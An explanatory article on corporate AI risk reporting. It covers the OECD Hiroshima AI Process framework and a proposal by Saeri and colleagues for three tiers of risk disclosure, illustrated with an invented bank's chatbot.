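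The OECD runs the *Hiroshima AI Process* reporting framework for the G7. In the first round of public reports, in 2025, 24 organisations answered open-ended questions about how they manage AI risks. Saeri and colleagues cite reviewers who found the answers general, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify.

Version 2.0, from May 2026, has more structured questions, with separate ones for model developers, application providers and deployers. It also covers AI agents and systemic risks, but nobody verifies the answers. It has no questions about which risks an organisation faces or which mitigation addresses each risk, so a company could complete a report without naming any of its own risks.

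### The proposal for three tiers of reporting

Saeri and colleagues propose that companies report on three groups of risks. All large companies would report on a common core of risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI. Each company would also report on the risks its sector is vulnerable to and the risks it is responsible for because of its role. In their example, a large bank that deploys AI would report on cyberattacks, fraud and multi-agent risks, and would link each mitigation to a risk.

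A common core would make companies easier to compare, and readers would notice if a company left out an awkward risk. The sector tier builds on what companies already do to some extent. A company can name a risk without helping attackers. For example, a bank can acknowledge that fraudsters target its chatbot without describing its defences.

Climate reporting offers some evidence that disclosure can change behaviour. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar European companies, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. But AI harms have no common unit like the tonne used for emissions. If companies only had to name their risks, they could all publish the same generic text without changing what they do.

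The bank example also shows how broad groups can miss the risks of a particular deployment. If neither of the bank's assistants exchanges messages with other AI systems, the bank would report on a multi-agent risk it does not have, while none of the three entries would cover a wrong mortgage date. The scheme would work better if companies could mark a risk as irrelevant and give a reason, as ISO/IEC 42001 allows for controls. It would also work better if they had to add the main risks of their most important deployments. The sector and role tiers would need updating as AI changes, since they would start from ratings that experts gave in 2025.

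An entry for the invented bank's public assistant might read: "The assistant answers most questions about payment dates with a fixed sentence from the payment system, but we estimate that 20 to 100 wrong dates a month still reach customers. We refund any late fees that result." Unlike a statement that the bank "uses AI responsibly", this entry is specific enough for a regulator to check by comparing a sample of chats with the payment records.
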